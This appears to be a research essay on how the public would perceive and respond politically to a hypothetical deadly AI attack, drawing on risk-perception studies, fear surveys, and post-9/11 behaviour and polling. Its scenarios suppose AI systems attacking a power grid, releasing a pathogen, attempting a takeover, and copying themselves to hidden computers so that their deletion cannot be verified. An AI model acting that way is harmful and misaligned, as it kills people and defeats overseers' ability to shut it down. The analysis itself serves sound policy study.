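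The dread score was also composed differently from the classic one. Instead of using the 1978 scale for catastrophic potential, the Italian workers rated whether few or many people were exposed to the hazard. A chatbot with millions of users could score high on that question even with someone who had never imagined it killing anybody. In several older studies, exposure was a separate factor from dread.

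AI seemed almost the least risky hazard, which is odd given its place in the upper right corner. The correlations offer an explanation. For all seven hazards, workers who dreaded the hazard more also thought it riskier, but unknown risk was only weakly related to overall risk, and in some cases the relation was not statistically significant. AI's unfamiliarity apparently did little to make it seem dangerous. If that holds more widely, an attack would make AI seem riskier mainly by raising dread. It might even lower the unknown score, since people would learn a lot about AI systems from months of news coverage.

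Experts, like lay people, are uncertain about the risks of AI. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, assessed six global risks for the US government. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, they expected the risks from supervolcanoes and asteroids to stay constant or fall over the next decade, but found the uncertainties about AI too large to say with any confidence how much its risk would change. A well-informed person asked to rate how well science understands each risk could therefore reasonably give AI an alarming score.

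Carbone and colleagues sorted the workers into four groups, including one with the highest dread and unknown scores and one that found digital threats manageable, but the groups overlap heavily. Their average silhouette width was only 0.10, on a scale from −1 to 1 where values near 0 mean that people fit a neighbouring group about as well as their own. The workers are probably better described as a gradual range from calm to alarmed than as four types.

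Workers in both halves of the sample thought they were less at risk from cybersecurity threats than other people of their age and expertise, and the IT workers were especially confident. Some of that confidence may be justified, since a careful person can check a link before clicking on it, but such care would be of little use in a blackout. The ratings describe hazards that people think they can partly avoid, and their definition of generative AI covered its products (text, images and video from tools such as ChatGPT), not anything it might do on its own.

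### AI among Americans' fears

The best recent source for comparing fear of AI with fear of physical dangers is a yearly Chapman University survey that asks Americans how afraid they are of a long list of things. KPQ's *America's Top Fears Just Changed* (2026) gives the latest top ten, in which AI appears twice. The table compares the percentages for some of these fears with those in Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 11 High to Low* (2025), which count people who said they were "afraid" or "very afraid".

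| Fear | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt government officials | 69.1 | 61.1 |
| The US becoming involved in another world war | 55.3 | 58.0 |
| AI harming the political process | – | 51.9 |
| Economic or financial collapse | 58.2 | 50.6 |
| AI hurting the economy | – | 49.7 |
| Biological warfare | 52.3 | 48.2 |
| Terrorist attack | 49.9 | 47.3 |
| AI replacing people at work | 49.2 | Outside the top ten |

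AI's rank above terrorism and germ warfare in 2026 is weaker evidence of growing fear than it looks, because the two AI items in that year's top ten seem to be new questions with no earlier figures for comparison. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) lists that year's fears alphabetically, and its only entry under "Artificial Intelligence" concerns jobs.

Most of the older fears in the table had also declined. AI harming politics ranked third in 2026 with 51.9 percent, but the same percentage would have ranked 13th a year earlier. Small shifts could also change the ranks, because fewer than five percentage points separate third place from tenth.

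Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes these fears as worries about what AI might do to the financial and political system, which differ from fear of a destructive attack. Someone who expects fake videos to ruin an election is afraid of AI, but not in the way people are afraid of a nuclear reactor. The survey also does not measure gut-level dread, control or catastrophic potential, so "very afraid" could mean either steady worry or horror.

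Other items on the list are closer to the harm that AI systems might cause by attacking the grid or releasing a pathogen. In 2025, 55.9 percent of Americans were afraid of cyber-terrorism, 52.3 percent of biological warfare and 47.1 percent of the electrical grid collapsing. None of these items mentions AI as the cause, so the results don't show whether people would be more afraid of a blackout if AI systems caused it.

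Some survey evidence supports the view that familiarity limits fear. According to Kishor Alo (2026), a Bengali news outlet, 46 percent of people who used AI at least weekly were afraid that it would harm politics, compared with 55 percent of those who never used it. The difference is modest, and David Brancaccio, who covered the survey for Marketplace, could not tell from the data whether using AI builds trust or whether optimists about technology are more likely to use AI.

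Chapman collected the 2026 answers in the spring, which makes them a possible baseline for the polls taken that autumn.

### What people think could end the world

Surveys about human extinction are more relevant to a failed AI takeover because they cover the worst harm AI could do. When US adults chose the most likely cause of extinction from a list in April 2023, only 4 percent picked AI. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, asked British adults to name the three causes they thought most likely in the next 100 years, without giving them a list. It estimated that 58 percent would name climate change, 42 percent nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, 37 percent pandemics, 10 percent natural disasters and 9 percent AI.

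The rise from 4 to 9 percent does not show that concern doubled in about a year, because the British respondents had three answers each and the surveys covered different countries. The five British percentages add up to 156, and AI's 9 is about 6 percent of that total, which is not far from 4 percent. However, the British figure may be too low, because people who have to think of an answer themselves will miss causes that a list would have reminded them of. Few people in either country thought of AI first when they thought about extinction, and that is about all the two surveys safely show.

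Both surveys asked what people thought was likely, not what they dreaded. A person can be horrified by the idea of machines seizing control while thinking it very unlikely. One way to separate the two is to ask about likelihood and severity in turn, as GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, did for 15 global risks, including harm from AI, in work published in 2019. On average, Americans rated a failure to address climate change as slightly more likely than a failure of regional or global governance (56 percent against 55 percent), but gave it a lower impact score (2.25 against 2.46).

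The unprompted answers show what comes to mind when people think about catastrophe, and an attack would probably change that fastest. Nuclear weapons have been in the news, in films and in history lessons for eighty years. After a deadly AI attack, many more people would presumably mention AI unprompted, even if the attack was little evidence about the chance of extinction.

Newer research on beliefs about the end of the world suggests that expecting a catastrophe is different from wanting the government to prevent it. Matthew Billet, of the University of California, Irvine, surveyed 3,400 people, and Dagens' *One in three Americans believe the world will end in their lifetime* reports that about a third expected to see the world end. They largely disagreed about the cause, with some expecting climate change and others nuclear war, new diseases or emerging technologies.

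Billet's team found five ways in which beliefs about the end of the world differ: how soon people think it will come, whether humans will cause it, whether supernatural forces are involved, whether individuals can influence the outcome, and whether the end would be good. People who thought climate change could cause the apocalypse were more likely to support environmental policies. Those who saw the end as fulfilling a prophecy might think that no human action could alter it.

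Two people could both see a large AI attack as the start of the end of the world, yet disagree about strict laws. Someone who blames the companies and thinks they can be stopped has a reason to call for such laws, while someone who sees a prophecy coming true may see no point in them. Their scores for dread and catastrophic potential might be identical. The 1978 scale for control would not separate them either, because it covers personal skill and care, not whether a government can prevent the disaster.

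### What alarming headlines do to other worries

Some critics argue that warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from harm AI is already doing. The same concern would apply after an attack, when frightening news would be widespread. The public might demand protection from rogue AI systems and lose interest in other problems.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The researchers compared how concerned the groups were about different kinds of risk.

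Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks, but didn't make them less concerned about immediate harms. People worried much more about the immediate harms to begin with. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, cites the experiments as evidence that worries about AI tend to accompany rather than replace one another. Hoes was more cautious in a University of Zurich release, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

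These results make it more likely that fear after an attack would add to existing concerns about AI. People who already worried about their jobs would still worry about them, and demands for tighter control of AI systems could join older demands about work or privacy. But participants could say they were very concerned about everything, because rating one risk highly didn't require them to rate another lower. Parliaments have limited time, so a bill on rogue AI could still displace one on biased hiring software even if the public cared about both.

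Headlines are also a mild treatment compared with an attack. A participant who reads a prediction that AI could destroy humanity knows that it hasn't happened, and can take it as an opinion. Such warnings may rouse people so little partly because they are abstract. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by the Seismic Foundation and others, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children mobilised them most and existential risk least. It recommends campaigning on everyday concerns. After an attack, however, the catastrophic risk would have identifiable victims, and it is hard to say whether it would still mobilise people least.

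### A rating study of an attack

All of these surveys measured opinions about AI as a technology, a product or a possible cause of social harm or extinction. None measured how people rate an attack with a known method and death toll. Researchers could collect those ratings quite cheaply by describing the same disaster to different people and changing only its cause.

Four groups would read about the three-day blackout that kills a dozen people. The first would read that AI systems caused it without authorisation, the second that foreign hackers did, the third that faulty software did, and the fourth that a storm did. An epidemic could likewise come from AI systems, terrorists, a laboratory accident or an animal. The number of deaths would be the same in each version, because otherwise respondents might imagine a larger toll when they read "AI", and the researchers could not tell whether the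 AI or the toll had frightened them.

The comparisons would then answer separate questions:

| Comparison | What a difference in dread would suggest |
|---|---|
| AI systems and hackers | Whether AI adds to the fear of a deliberate attack |
| Hackers and faulty software | Whether intent adds to the fear of a technical failure |
| AI systems and faulty software | Whether people see a rogue AI as more than a malfunction |
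| Faulty software and a storm | Whether a human-made cause adds to the fear of a blackout |

Respondents would rate each event on the nine original scales. They would also say whether they thought anyone or anything had intended the deaths, and how much they saw the event as a sign of worse to come. Everyone would also rate a reactor accident and a terrorist bombing with the same death toll, so that the researchers could compare the AI attack with familiar dangers. For a wider comparison, they could borrow the list in RAND's *U.S. Adults' Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards*, which covers harm from AI, asteroids, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. AI and nuclear war are the only hazards on that list that could involve a deliberate attack without a natural counterpart, so the researchers would need to add some terrorist and industrial disasters.

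Assuming again that answers have a standard deviation of 1.7 points, the researchers would need about 180 people to read each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a half-point difference between two versions. If every participant read one blackout and one epidemic, about 720 people would be enough for all eight descriptions. Studying differences between parties or between users and non-users of AI would take several times as many.

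To connect the ratings with politics, the questionnaire would have to include specific demands and what people would give up to meet them. Oregon Research Institute's *The End of the World* describes a project that takes this approach to global catastrophes, including AI. The project covers how necessary people think action is, which protective policies they prefer, and what progress they would give up on other problems, such as meeting basic needs. Someone who supports licensing AI developers when the question mentions no cost might change their mind if licensing meant more expensive software or less money for hospitals.

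The most useful result might be how well a person's rating of "AI" predicts their rating of the AI attack. If the two are closely related, existing polls are a reasonable guide to who would be most frightened. If they are barely related, we can't infer much from public calm today about how people would react to an attack. Reading about a dozen invented deaths is very different from hearing about real ones, so the study would be better at ranking the versions by how frightening they are than at predicting how frightened people would be.

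## How fear depends on the number of deaths and fades with time

The invented grid attack kills a dozen people, but AI systems might kill thousands or millions. The dread ratings imply that people would fear a deadlier attack more, but they don't show how much more or how long the fear would last. Experiments with imagined disasters give some idea of how much more, and the behaviour and poll answers of people who lived through terrorist attacks give some idea of how long.

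### Fear levels off at about 100 deaths

Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2012), in *The Risks We Dread*, asked people to imagine that a disease, poisonous fumes or an earthquake would kill people in their town within a week. Each participant read a death toll of 10, 100 or 1,000 and rated how afraid they would be, from 0 to 10. The table gives the change in average fear in five of the experiments. In the last of the five, participants imagined the disease killing people in their country instead of their town.

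| Scenario and participants | From 10 to 100 deaths | From 100 to 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Disease, 83 Spanish students | +1.4 | −0.04 |
| Factory fumes, 30 Americans | +1.6 | +0.13 |
| Disease, 138 Spanish students | +1.2 | −0.3 |
| Disease, about 85 German internet users | +1.8 | +0.15 |
| Disease, 90 German students | +1.4 | −0.3 |

Some of these experiments were very small. Only about ten people read each version of the factory accident, and the rise of 1.6 points had a standard error of 1.1, so it is weak evidence on its own. The five results together are more convincing. A rough pooled estimate, weighted toward the more precise experiments, is a rise of 1.3 points from 10 to 100 deaths, then a change of −0.2 points from 100 to 1,000 (95 percent confidence interval about −0.6 to 0.3).

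Average fear of 100 deaths was never above 8, so the scale left room for higher ratings of 1,000 deaths. Participants also distinguished between the numbers, rating 1,000 as larger than 100 and saying that losing 1,000 euros would upset them more than losing 100 euros. But each person saw only one death toll, and people who compared the two would presumably call the disaster with 1,000 deaths worse.

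Galesic and Garcia-Retamero suggest that people are most afraid of losing everyone they know. For most of human history, people lived in bands of 20 to 50, within local communities of perhaps 100 to 200, and someone who lost the whole group might not have survived alone. A disaster that kills 100 people could wipe out a person's social circle, so one that kills 1,000 can't do much more damage to it.

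In another experiment, 86 Americans said how many deaths would make them as afraid as possible. The median answer was 100, and the median size of their social circles was 77. However, the evidence that fear levels off is stronger than the evidence that social circle size explains it. The correlation between the size of a person's circle and the toll they named was only 0.11. The German students' fear also levelled off at 100 deaths, even though a disease that killed 100 people in a country of about 80 million would leave almost everybody's circle untouched.

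### Concern for distant victims

People can also be upset about a disaster that doesn't threaten them, but research finds that their concern per victim falls as the number of victims grows, an effect called psychic numbing or psychophysical numbing. In a 1997 study by David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and two colleagues, people valued saving 4,500 lives in a refugee camp less when the camp was larger.

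Suppose concern rises with the square root of the number of deaths. A million deaths would then cause 100 times as much concern as 100 deaths, even though 10,000 times as many people died, so the concern per victim would be a hundredth as large. Total concern still rises in this example, but some studies of charity have found that people become less willing to give as the number of people suffering grows.

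Galesic and Garcia-Retamero tested whether their plateau was the same effect by also asking the German students about a disease in Egypt. Fear averaged 3.5, compared with 5.6 for a disease in Germany, and didn't change significantly with the number of deaths. By analogy, people in countries that an AI attack didn't hit might be only moderately afraid, however many people it killed. But software can cross borders more easily than most diseases, so people might see an attack abroad as a threat to themselves.

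### How people judge human extinction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying, or between 80 percent and 100 percent dying.

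People who count deaths will choose the first difference, while those who care most about the loss of all future generations will choose the second, because humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe. Only 23 percent of the British sample and 19 percent of the American sample chose the second.

The answers depended heavily on what people had in mind. When British participants read that humanity could have a long future if it survived, 50 percent chose the second difference, and 77 percent did when they also read that this future would be better than today in every way. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the immediate deaths and suffering unless something draws their attention to the long term.

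A failed AI takeover might draw attention to the risk of human extinction, since people would argue about what would have happened if the takeover had succeeded. It is less clear whether this would change political priorities. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that 63 percent of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when another sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

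One possible reason is that people think extinction is too unlikely. The median American put its chance this century at 5 percent and said it would have to be 30 percent to become the top priority. Coleman and colleagues asked some of the 1,000 people in an experiment the same question about a risk to a city of one million before asking about extinction, to bring out how much worse extinction would be. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 to 9.5 percent, but it didn't change how people ranked extinction against other issues. An attack that made extinction seem more likely might therefore alarm people without moving extinction above hospitals and schools among their priorities.

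### Hundreds of deaths and millions

These studies suggest that an attack killing a few hundred people could cause nearly as much fear as one killing several thousand. Of the three invented attacks, only the one on the grid has a death toll clearly below the point where fear levels off. The failed takeover kills 5,000 people and the pathogen tens of thousands, but there is little reason to expect that difference to affect fear much.

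An attack that killed millions would be different because many people would have lost somebody they knew, which the questionnaires could not capture. If the deaths were spread evenly over the roughly 340 million people in the United States, and everyone had a social circle of 77, about one person in 9,000 would have lost somebody they knew after an attack that killed 500 people. After one million deaths, the share would be one in five, and after ten million, nine in ten. Real deaths would cluster in particular places, but after a large enough attack the public would be grieving as well as frightened.

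### Driving after September 11

Frightened people sometimes change their behavior, and this can be a better measure of fear than a rating. In the best-known example, the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that some died on the road as a result. His first article, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), covered three months and estimated 353 extra deaths. He extended the analysis in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006).

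Americans flew 20 percent fewer passenger miles in October 2001 than a year earlier, 17 percent fewer in November and 12 percent fewer in December. There is no record of how many people drove instead, so Gigerenzer looked at total miles driven, especially on rural interstate highways, which carry much of the long-distance traffic.

| Change from the same months a year earlier (%) | All roads | Rural interstates |
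|---|---|---|
| January–August 2001 | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| October–December 2001 | +2.8 | +5.2 |
| January–March 2002 | +3.1 | +3.7 |
| April–September 2002 | +2.9 | +2.2 |
| October 2002–March 2003 | +0.5 | −0.2 |

He then compared the fatal crashes in each month with the average for that month in 1996–2000. He added nine to each average because crashes in 2001 were already slightly above average before the attacks. There were 317 more fatal crashes than expected from October to December 2001, and another 1,188 from January to September 2002. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, these 1,505 extra crashes come to 1,595 deaths, about six times the number of passengers who died on the four planes. After a year, fatal crashes returned to the baseline.

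Gigerenzer thought traffic had returned to normal at the same time, but the figures don't show this. The last row of the table compares driving with an earlier period that already included the extra driving. Over two years, driving on all roads had grown by about 3.5 percent, compared with the 1.8 percent that growth of 0.9 percent a year would have produced. If the extra driving continued but the extra deaths stopped, the driving may not explain all of the deaths.

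The size of the effect is also uncertain. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, adjusted for weather, road conditions and long-term trends, and estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001, nearly as many as Gigerenzer found in the whole quarter. They thought the attacks might account for up to 2,300 road deaths in all.

### More driving or worse driving

Su and colleagues reanalysed the data from the first three months after the attacks in *Driving under the influence (of stress)* (2009) and found no significant national increase in miles driven or traffic deaths. But in the Northeast they found more deaths, and more fatal accidents in which police cited someone for alcohol or drugs. They suggested that stress made people near the attacks drive badly, which would mean the extra deaths were caused by fear but not by people avoiding planes.

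The test that found no significant increase in driving is weak evidence against Gigerenzer, because it used only nine monthly totals and could easily have missed a real change. A comparison of the 50 states and Washington, D.C., uses more data. In the last three months of 2001, monthly driving rose by an average of 27 miles per inhabitant from a year earlier, compared with a usual rise of 10 miles. Driving increased more in states closer to New York, where stress was probably greatest, but the length of a state's highways per inhabitant predicted the increase even better. Traffic deaths rose most in the states where driving increased most.

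This suggests that fear affected behaviour mainly where people had a convenient alternative to flying. It doesn't rule out Su's explanation, because Americans apparently drove less safely as well as driving more. Deaths per mile driven rose by 4 percent nationally and 11 percent in the Northeast.

Even the state figures can't show that the people who died would otherwise have flown. A critique that borrowed Gigerenzer's title, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, raised the possibility that his argument was an example of the ecological fallacy, which means drawing conclusions about individuals from totals. Critics of the dread ratings objected to averages for much the same reason. New security checks had also made flying slower, so some travellers may have driven to avoid the queues.

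### Madrid, London and Tokyo

On March 11, 2004, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. López-Rousseau repeated Gigerenzer's test in *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* and found that Spaniards took fewer trains afterward, but highway traffic and fatal road accidents also fell. Gigerenzer thought this might be because Spain had less of a car culture, better public transport and decades of experience with terrorism.

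von Winterfeldt and Prager (2010), in *Estimating behavioral changes for transportation modes after terrorist attacks*, brought together studies of four attacks.

| Attack | Deaths | Fall in use of the attacked transport | Use of other transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2001 | About 3,000 | 6% on average over two years | More driving |
| Madrid, 2004 | About 200 | 5% on average over two months | No increase found |
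| London, 2005 | 52 | 8.3% on average over four months | More cycling and motorcycling |
| Tokyo, 1995 | 12 | No significant fall | No change |

The death toll doesn't predict these reactions well. London had about a quarter of Madrid's deaths, but more passengers stayed away, and for longer. Station closures caused part of the fall in passenger numbers. The researchers attributed 82 percent of the fall to fear, but this was what remained after they accounted for closures, delays, weather and the economy, so it includes the effects of anything else they hadn't measured.

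The nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway is the most surprising case, because passengers kept travelling even though the attack had almost every quality that people dread. They may have done so because they had no other way to get to work. The Kobe earthquake had also killed more than 6,000 people two months earlier, which may have made the attack's 12 deaths seem less shocking.

In all four places, most people carried on much as before. An AI attack might similarly cause only a small drop in AI use, even if it terrified the public. A person who avoids planes can't die in a hijacking, but avoiding chatbots wouldn't protect anyone from a blackout or an engineered virus.

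### How long worry about terrorism lasted

The American polling company Gallup has asked people since 1995 how worried they are that they or a family member will become a victim of terrorism. The table uses results collected in Gallup's *Terrorism* and shows the share who said they were very or somewhat worried.

| Date | Worried (%) |
|---|---|
| April 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing | 42 |
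| April 1996 | 35 |
| April 2000 | 24 |
| September 11, 2001 | 58 |
| October 5–6, 2001 | 59 |
| October 19–21, 2001 | 43 |
| November 26–27, 2001 | 35 |
| January 2004 | 28 |
| July 2005, after the London bombings | 47 |
| December 2015, after attacks in Paris and San Bernardino | 51 |
| August 2021 | 36 |

Within eight weeks of its October peak, worry had fallen about two-thirds of the way back to its April 2000 level. But it never settled at that level again, and averaged 40 percent across the 37 polls in the collection from 2002 to 2021.

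A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that considers American counterterrorism excessive, cites this as evidence that the attacks left a permanent fear. The change looks smaller when compared with polls from 1995 to 2000, which averaged 34 percent, and worry in late November 2001 was the same as in April 1996. Gallup took some of those earlier polls just after attacks, which raises the average, so the lasting increase was probably more than six points but less than the 16 points suggested by a comparison with April 2000 alone.

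Worry also rose again after new attacks, including some in other countries, and fell back each time. Expectations of an attack could also change quickly. On May 2, 2011, just after American forces had killed Osama bin Laden, 62 percent of Americans thought terrorism in the United States was likely in the coming weeks (Gallup, 2011). By August, 38 percent did.

People can worry about a threat without wanting politicians to make it a priority. Gallup's *Americans’ Worry About Terrorism Nears 5-Year Low* reports that in June 2009, 36 percent of Americans were worried about becoming victims of terrorism, but only 1 percent named it as the country's most important problem. If fear after an AI attack followed the same pattern, a large minority would still be worried years later, but strong pressure on politicians might last only months.

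### Laws passed while fear is high

A short period of fear can have lasting effects if governments pass laws during it. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which gave American authorities wider surveillance powers, and President George W. Bush signed it on October 26, 2001, less than seven weeks after the attacks. By then, worry had already dropped by 16 points from its peak. Some of the act's powers were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made most of them permanent in 2006.

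In Gallup's last poll before Bush signed the Patriot Act, 43 percent of Americans were worried about terrorism. The figure was again 43 percent in January 2006, shortly before Congress renewed the act, so by this measure the law had not outlasted the fear. It had, however, outlasted the period in which terrorism dominated politics. The Cato Institute notes that the share of Americans who considered terrorism the most important problem had not risen above 20 percent since 2002, while extra spending on domestic security since the attacks had passed $1 trillion.

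Cato's explanation is that politicians were responding to a public that remained afraid. But laws and budgets can also survive without much public support, because repeal takes effort, the agencies that carry them out have reason to defend them, and no politician wants to have abolished a safeguard just before the next attack. An AI law passed in the first two months could therefore still be in force long after most voters had turned to other problems, while a proposal that took two years to draft might come after public pressure to act had faded.

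### When nobody can show that the attacker is gone

The September 11 hijackers died in their attacks, but the organisation behind them survived. The Cato Institute suggests that fear persisted partly because Islamist terrorism seemed to belong to a large, shapeless conspiracy, which made it hard to convince people that the threat had ended. Even bin Laden's death raised confidence in the government for only a few months.

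AI systems could be a more extreme case. If copies of the model had spread to computers that nobody had found, there would be no leader to kill or capture, and it might be impossible to verify a developer's promise that it had deleted every copy. People could see every unexplained power failure as a second attack. Worry might then fall more slowly than it did in the autumn of 2001, or settle at a higher level.

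If the systems had instead run in a single data centre and investigators could show that they had never copied themselves elsewhere, the public might have better evidence that the attacker was gone than it ever had with al-Qaeda. But other developers would presumably still be running similar models, and people who feared those models would take little comfort from the deletion of the original systems. Pollsters would need to ask separately whether people think the original systems are still active and whether they expect different ones to attack, because proof of deletion could reduce the first fear without reducing the second.

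## How fear and anger shape the measures people support

The rating studies linked dread to a general wish for stricter regulation, so they offer little help in predicting what kind of law would pass soon after an attack. After an AI attack, competing proposals could include a ban, safety standards, prosecutions and, if the systems were running abroad, military action.

Experiments on emotion suggest that frightened people care much more about how bad an outcome is than about how likely it is. They also suggest that fear and anger lead people to support different policies, even when the same attack causes both emotions.

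### The price of avoiding an electric shock

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, argued that probabilities matter less when an outcome arouses strong feelings. In one experiment, they asked people how much they would pay to get out of an imagined study that carried some chance of a bad outcome. The outcome was losing $20 for some people and a brief, painful but harmless electric shock for others. Sunstein (2002) gives the median answers in *Probability Neglect*.

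| Bad outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People who weighted an outcome by its probability would pay about 99 times as much to avoid a 99 percent chance of it as to avoid a 1 percent chance. They offered 18 times as much for the $20 loss and less than one and a half times as much for the shock. If avoiding a 99 percent chance of a shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1 percent chance should be worth about 10 cents, but people offered roughly 70 times that. By the same calculation, avoiding a 1 percent chance of the $20 loss should be worth 18 cents, and people offered between five and six times that.

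The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect, which means reacting to how bad an outcome would be with little regard for how likely it is. He tested it on a more realistic danger by asking 83 University of Chicago law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some groups read that the risk was one in a million, and others that it was one in 100,000. Half of the groups read only that the risk was of cancer, and the others read a gruesome description of the disease eating away at the internal organs.

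| Cancer risk | Plain description, mean (median) | Gruesome description, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 ($25) | $133 ($100) |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194 ($100) | $241 ($100) |

When the risk was ten times as high, the mean offer rose by 173 percent with the plain description and by 81 percent with the gruesome one. Sunstein called this difference suggestive, but it was not statistically significant. The dollar increases were similar, at $123 for the plain description and $108 for the gruesome one. The percentages differ mainly because students who read the gruesome text offered more at the lower risk. Sunstein and Zeckhauser, in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, say that willingness to pay "did not vary" with a tenfold change in this risk. That fits the medians for the gruesome description but not the means.

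The study better supports the simpler claim that people respond too weakly to differences between small probabilities, whether or not they are upset. Overall, the tenfold increase in risk only about doubled the average offer. Sunstein also describes a study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues in which people would pay about the same for insurance against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. Each participant saw only one of these numbers, and most people have no sense of what such numbers mean.

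Other experiments do suggest that emotion matters. Peter Sandman and colleagues compared a risk that made people indignant, radiation from nuclear waste, with one that didn't, radon gas. People felt more threatened by the nuclear waste and were more willing to act against it, even when the stated risk was identical. This outrage affected their responses almost as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk did. When the researchers added comparisons with everyday risks, outrage still had about as much effect as a 2,000-fold difference.

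If an AI company told the public after an attack that another one was very unlikely, it would probably not calm many people, even if it was right.

### Bans and safety standards

If people neglect probability, they should value removing a danger much more than making it less likely. In the shock experiment, people would pay $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance of a shock and $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance. At those prices, cutting the chance from 99 percent to 1 percent would be worth $3, and removing the last 1 percent would be worth $7. For the $20 loss, the same cut would be worth $17 and removing the last 1 percent only $1.

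This is an inference, because the participants put a price on a chance of a shock, not on a reduction in that chance. But it fits what psychologists call the certainty effect. People seem to treat safety as all or nothing. Sunstein explains that they are much keener to reduce a risk from 1 percent to zero than from 4 percent to 3 percent, although the benefit is the same.

Licences, safety tests and inspections are among the less popular measures. They might make a second AI attack far less likely, but no regulator could honestly promise that it would never happen. Banning the systems that attacked, or deleting every copy, sounds like a complete solution, but it might not be one, since a national ban wouldn't bind foreign developers and some copies might survive. The public could easily overlook these gaps. Sunstein and Zeckhauser argue in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*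 (2010) that people facing a fearsome risk often exaggerate how much good a preventive measure will do.

However, people pay more attention to probability when they can see what they would have to give up for a precaution. Sunstein cites a study by Matthew Harrington that found frequent flyers were willing to give up less money and waiting time than other people to reduce the risk of an air disaster. Longer queues would affect them more often. People who use AI every day would have a similar reason to resist a general ban.

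Support should be greatest for narrow bans, such as a ban on AI systems that act on their own inside power grids or laboratories. Such a ban would seem to remove the danger without any loss that most voters would notice. A ban on all AI would also seem to remove the danger, but everyone would notice what they had lost. Safety standards would cause little disruption but would seem to offer less protection. This prediction would be wrong if people preferred standards to a narrow ban even when pollsters described both in equally strong terms.

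### Fear and anger in November 2001

Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but frightened people tend to feel uncertain and at the mercy of the situation, whereas angry people tend to feel sure of what happened and able to do something about it. Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, found that fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk and avoided taking risks. Angry people made optimistic estimates, closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful ones, and were more willing to take risks.

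After September 11, Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) extended this line of research from the laboratory to a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88, in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*. Participants answered at home in November 2001, through internet devices attached to their televisions (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003, *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*). They judged the probability of events in the next 12 months, such as being injured in a terrorist attack.

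Before asking these questions, the researchers tried to make some participants more afraid and others more angry. They used real media coverage of the attacks, chosen in pilot tests for the emotion it aroused, according to their account reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Security Perception* (2008). They weren't sure this would work, because laboratory subjects had usually had no strong views about the topic, while nearly every American already had strong feelings and a lot of information about September 11.

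Participants in the fear group estimated higher risks and planned more precautions than those in the anger group. The same pattern appeared among people who were naturally more fearful or more angry. Women gave higher risk estimates than men, and Lerner and colleagues found that differences in emotion explained 60 to 80 percent of that gap.

ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003) reports that anger increased support for deporting foreigners without valid visas, while fear increased support for a conciliatory policy. Angry people therefore wanted tougher action even though they thought the danger was smaller. This is a problem for any forecast that infers support for strict measures from perceived risk alone.

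Anger may have brought people's estimates closer to the truth. The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003) reports that participants on average estimated a 20 percent chance that a terrorist attack would directly affect them within a year, and a 48 percent chance for the average American. Both figures were far too high. But anger probably causes other errors. Baruch Fischhoff, one of the researchers, warned in Medical News Today (2005) that people who become angry may overestimate anti-terror programmes' chances of success.

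### Perceived threat and anxiety

A larger survey from the same months measured perceived threat and anxiety separately, though both are usually called "fear". For *Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies*, Huddy, Feldman and colleagues (2005) interviewed 1,549 American adults by telephone between October 2001 and March 2002. They measured perceived threat mainly by asking how concerned people were about further attacks on the country, and anxiety mainly by asking how often people had felt anxious, scared, worried or frightened.

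Perceived threat was much more common than anxiety. About 86 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about another attack, but only about 30 percent had felt frightened sometimes or very often. The two reactions were correlated at 0.57, but many people thought an attack likely without being especially anxious about it.

The table shows how the probability of supporting each measure differs between people with low (5th percentile) and high (95th percentile) levels of fear or anger, with the other emotion held constant. The estimates are for a white, politically moderate man who is average in other respects.

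| Measure | Overall support (%) | Perceived threat (points) | Anxiety (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More military action, even with significant US casualties | 72 | +21 | −14 |
| A leading US role in solving world problems | 63 | +24 | −14 |
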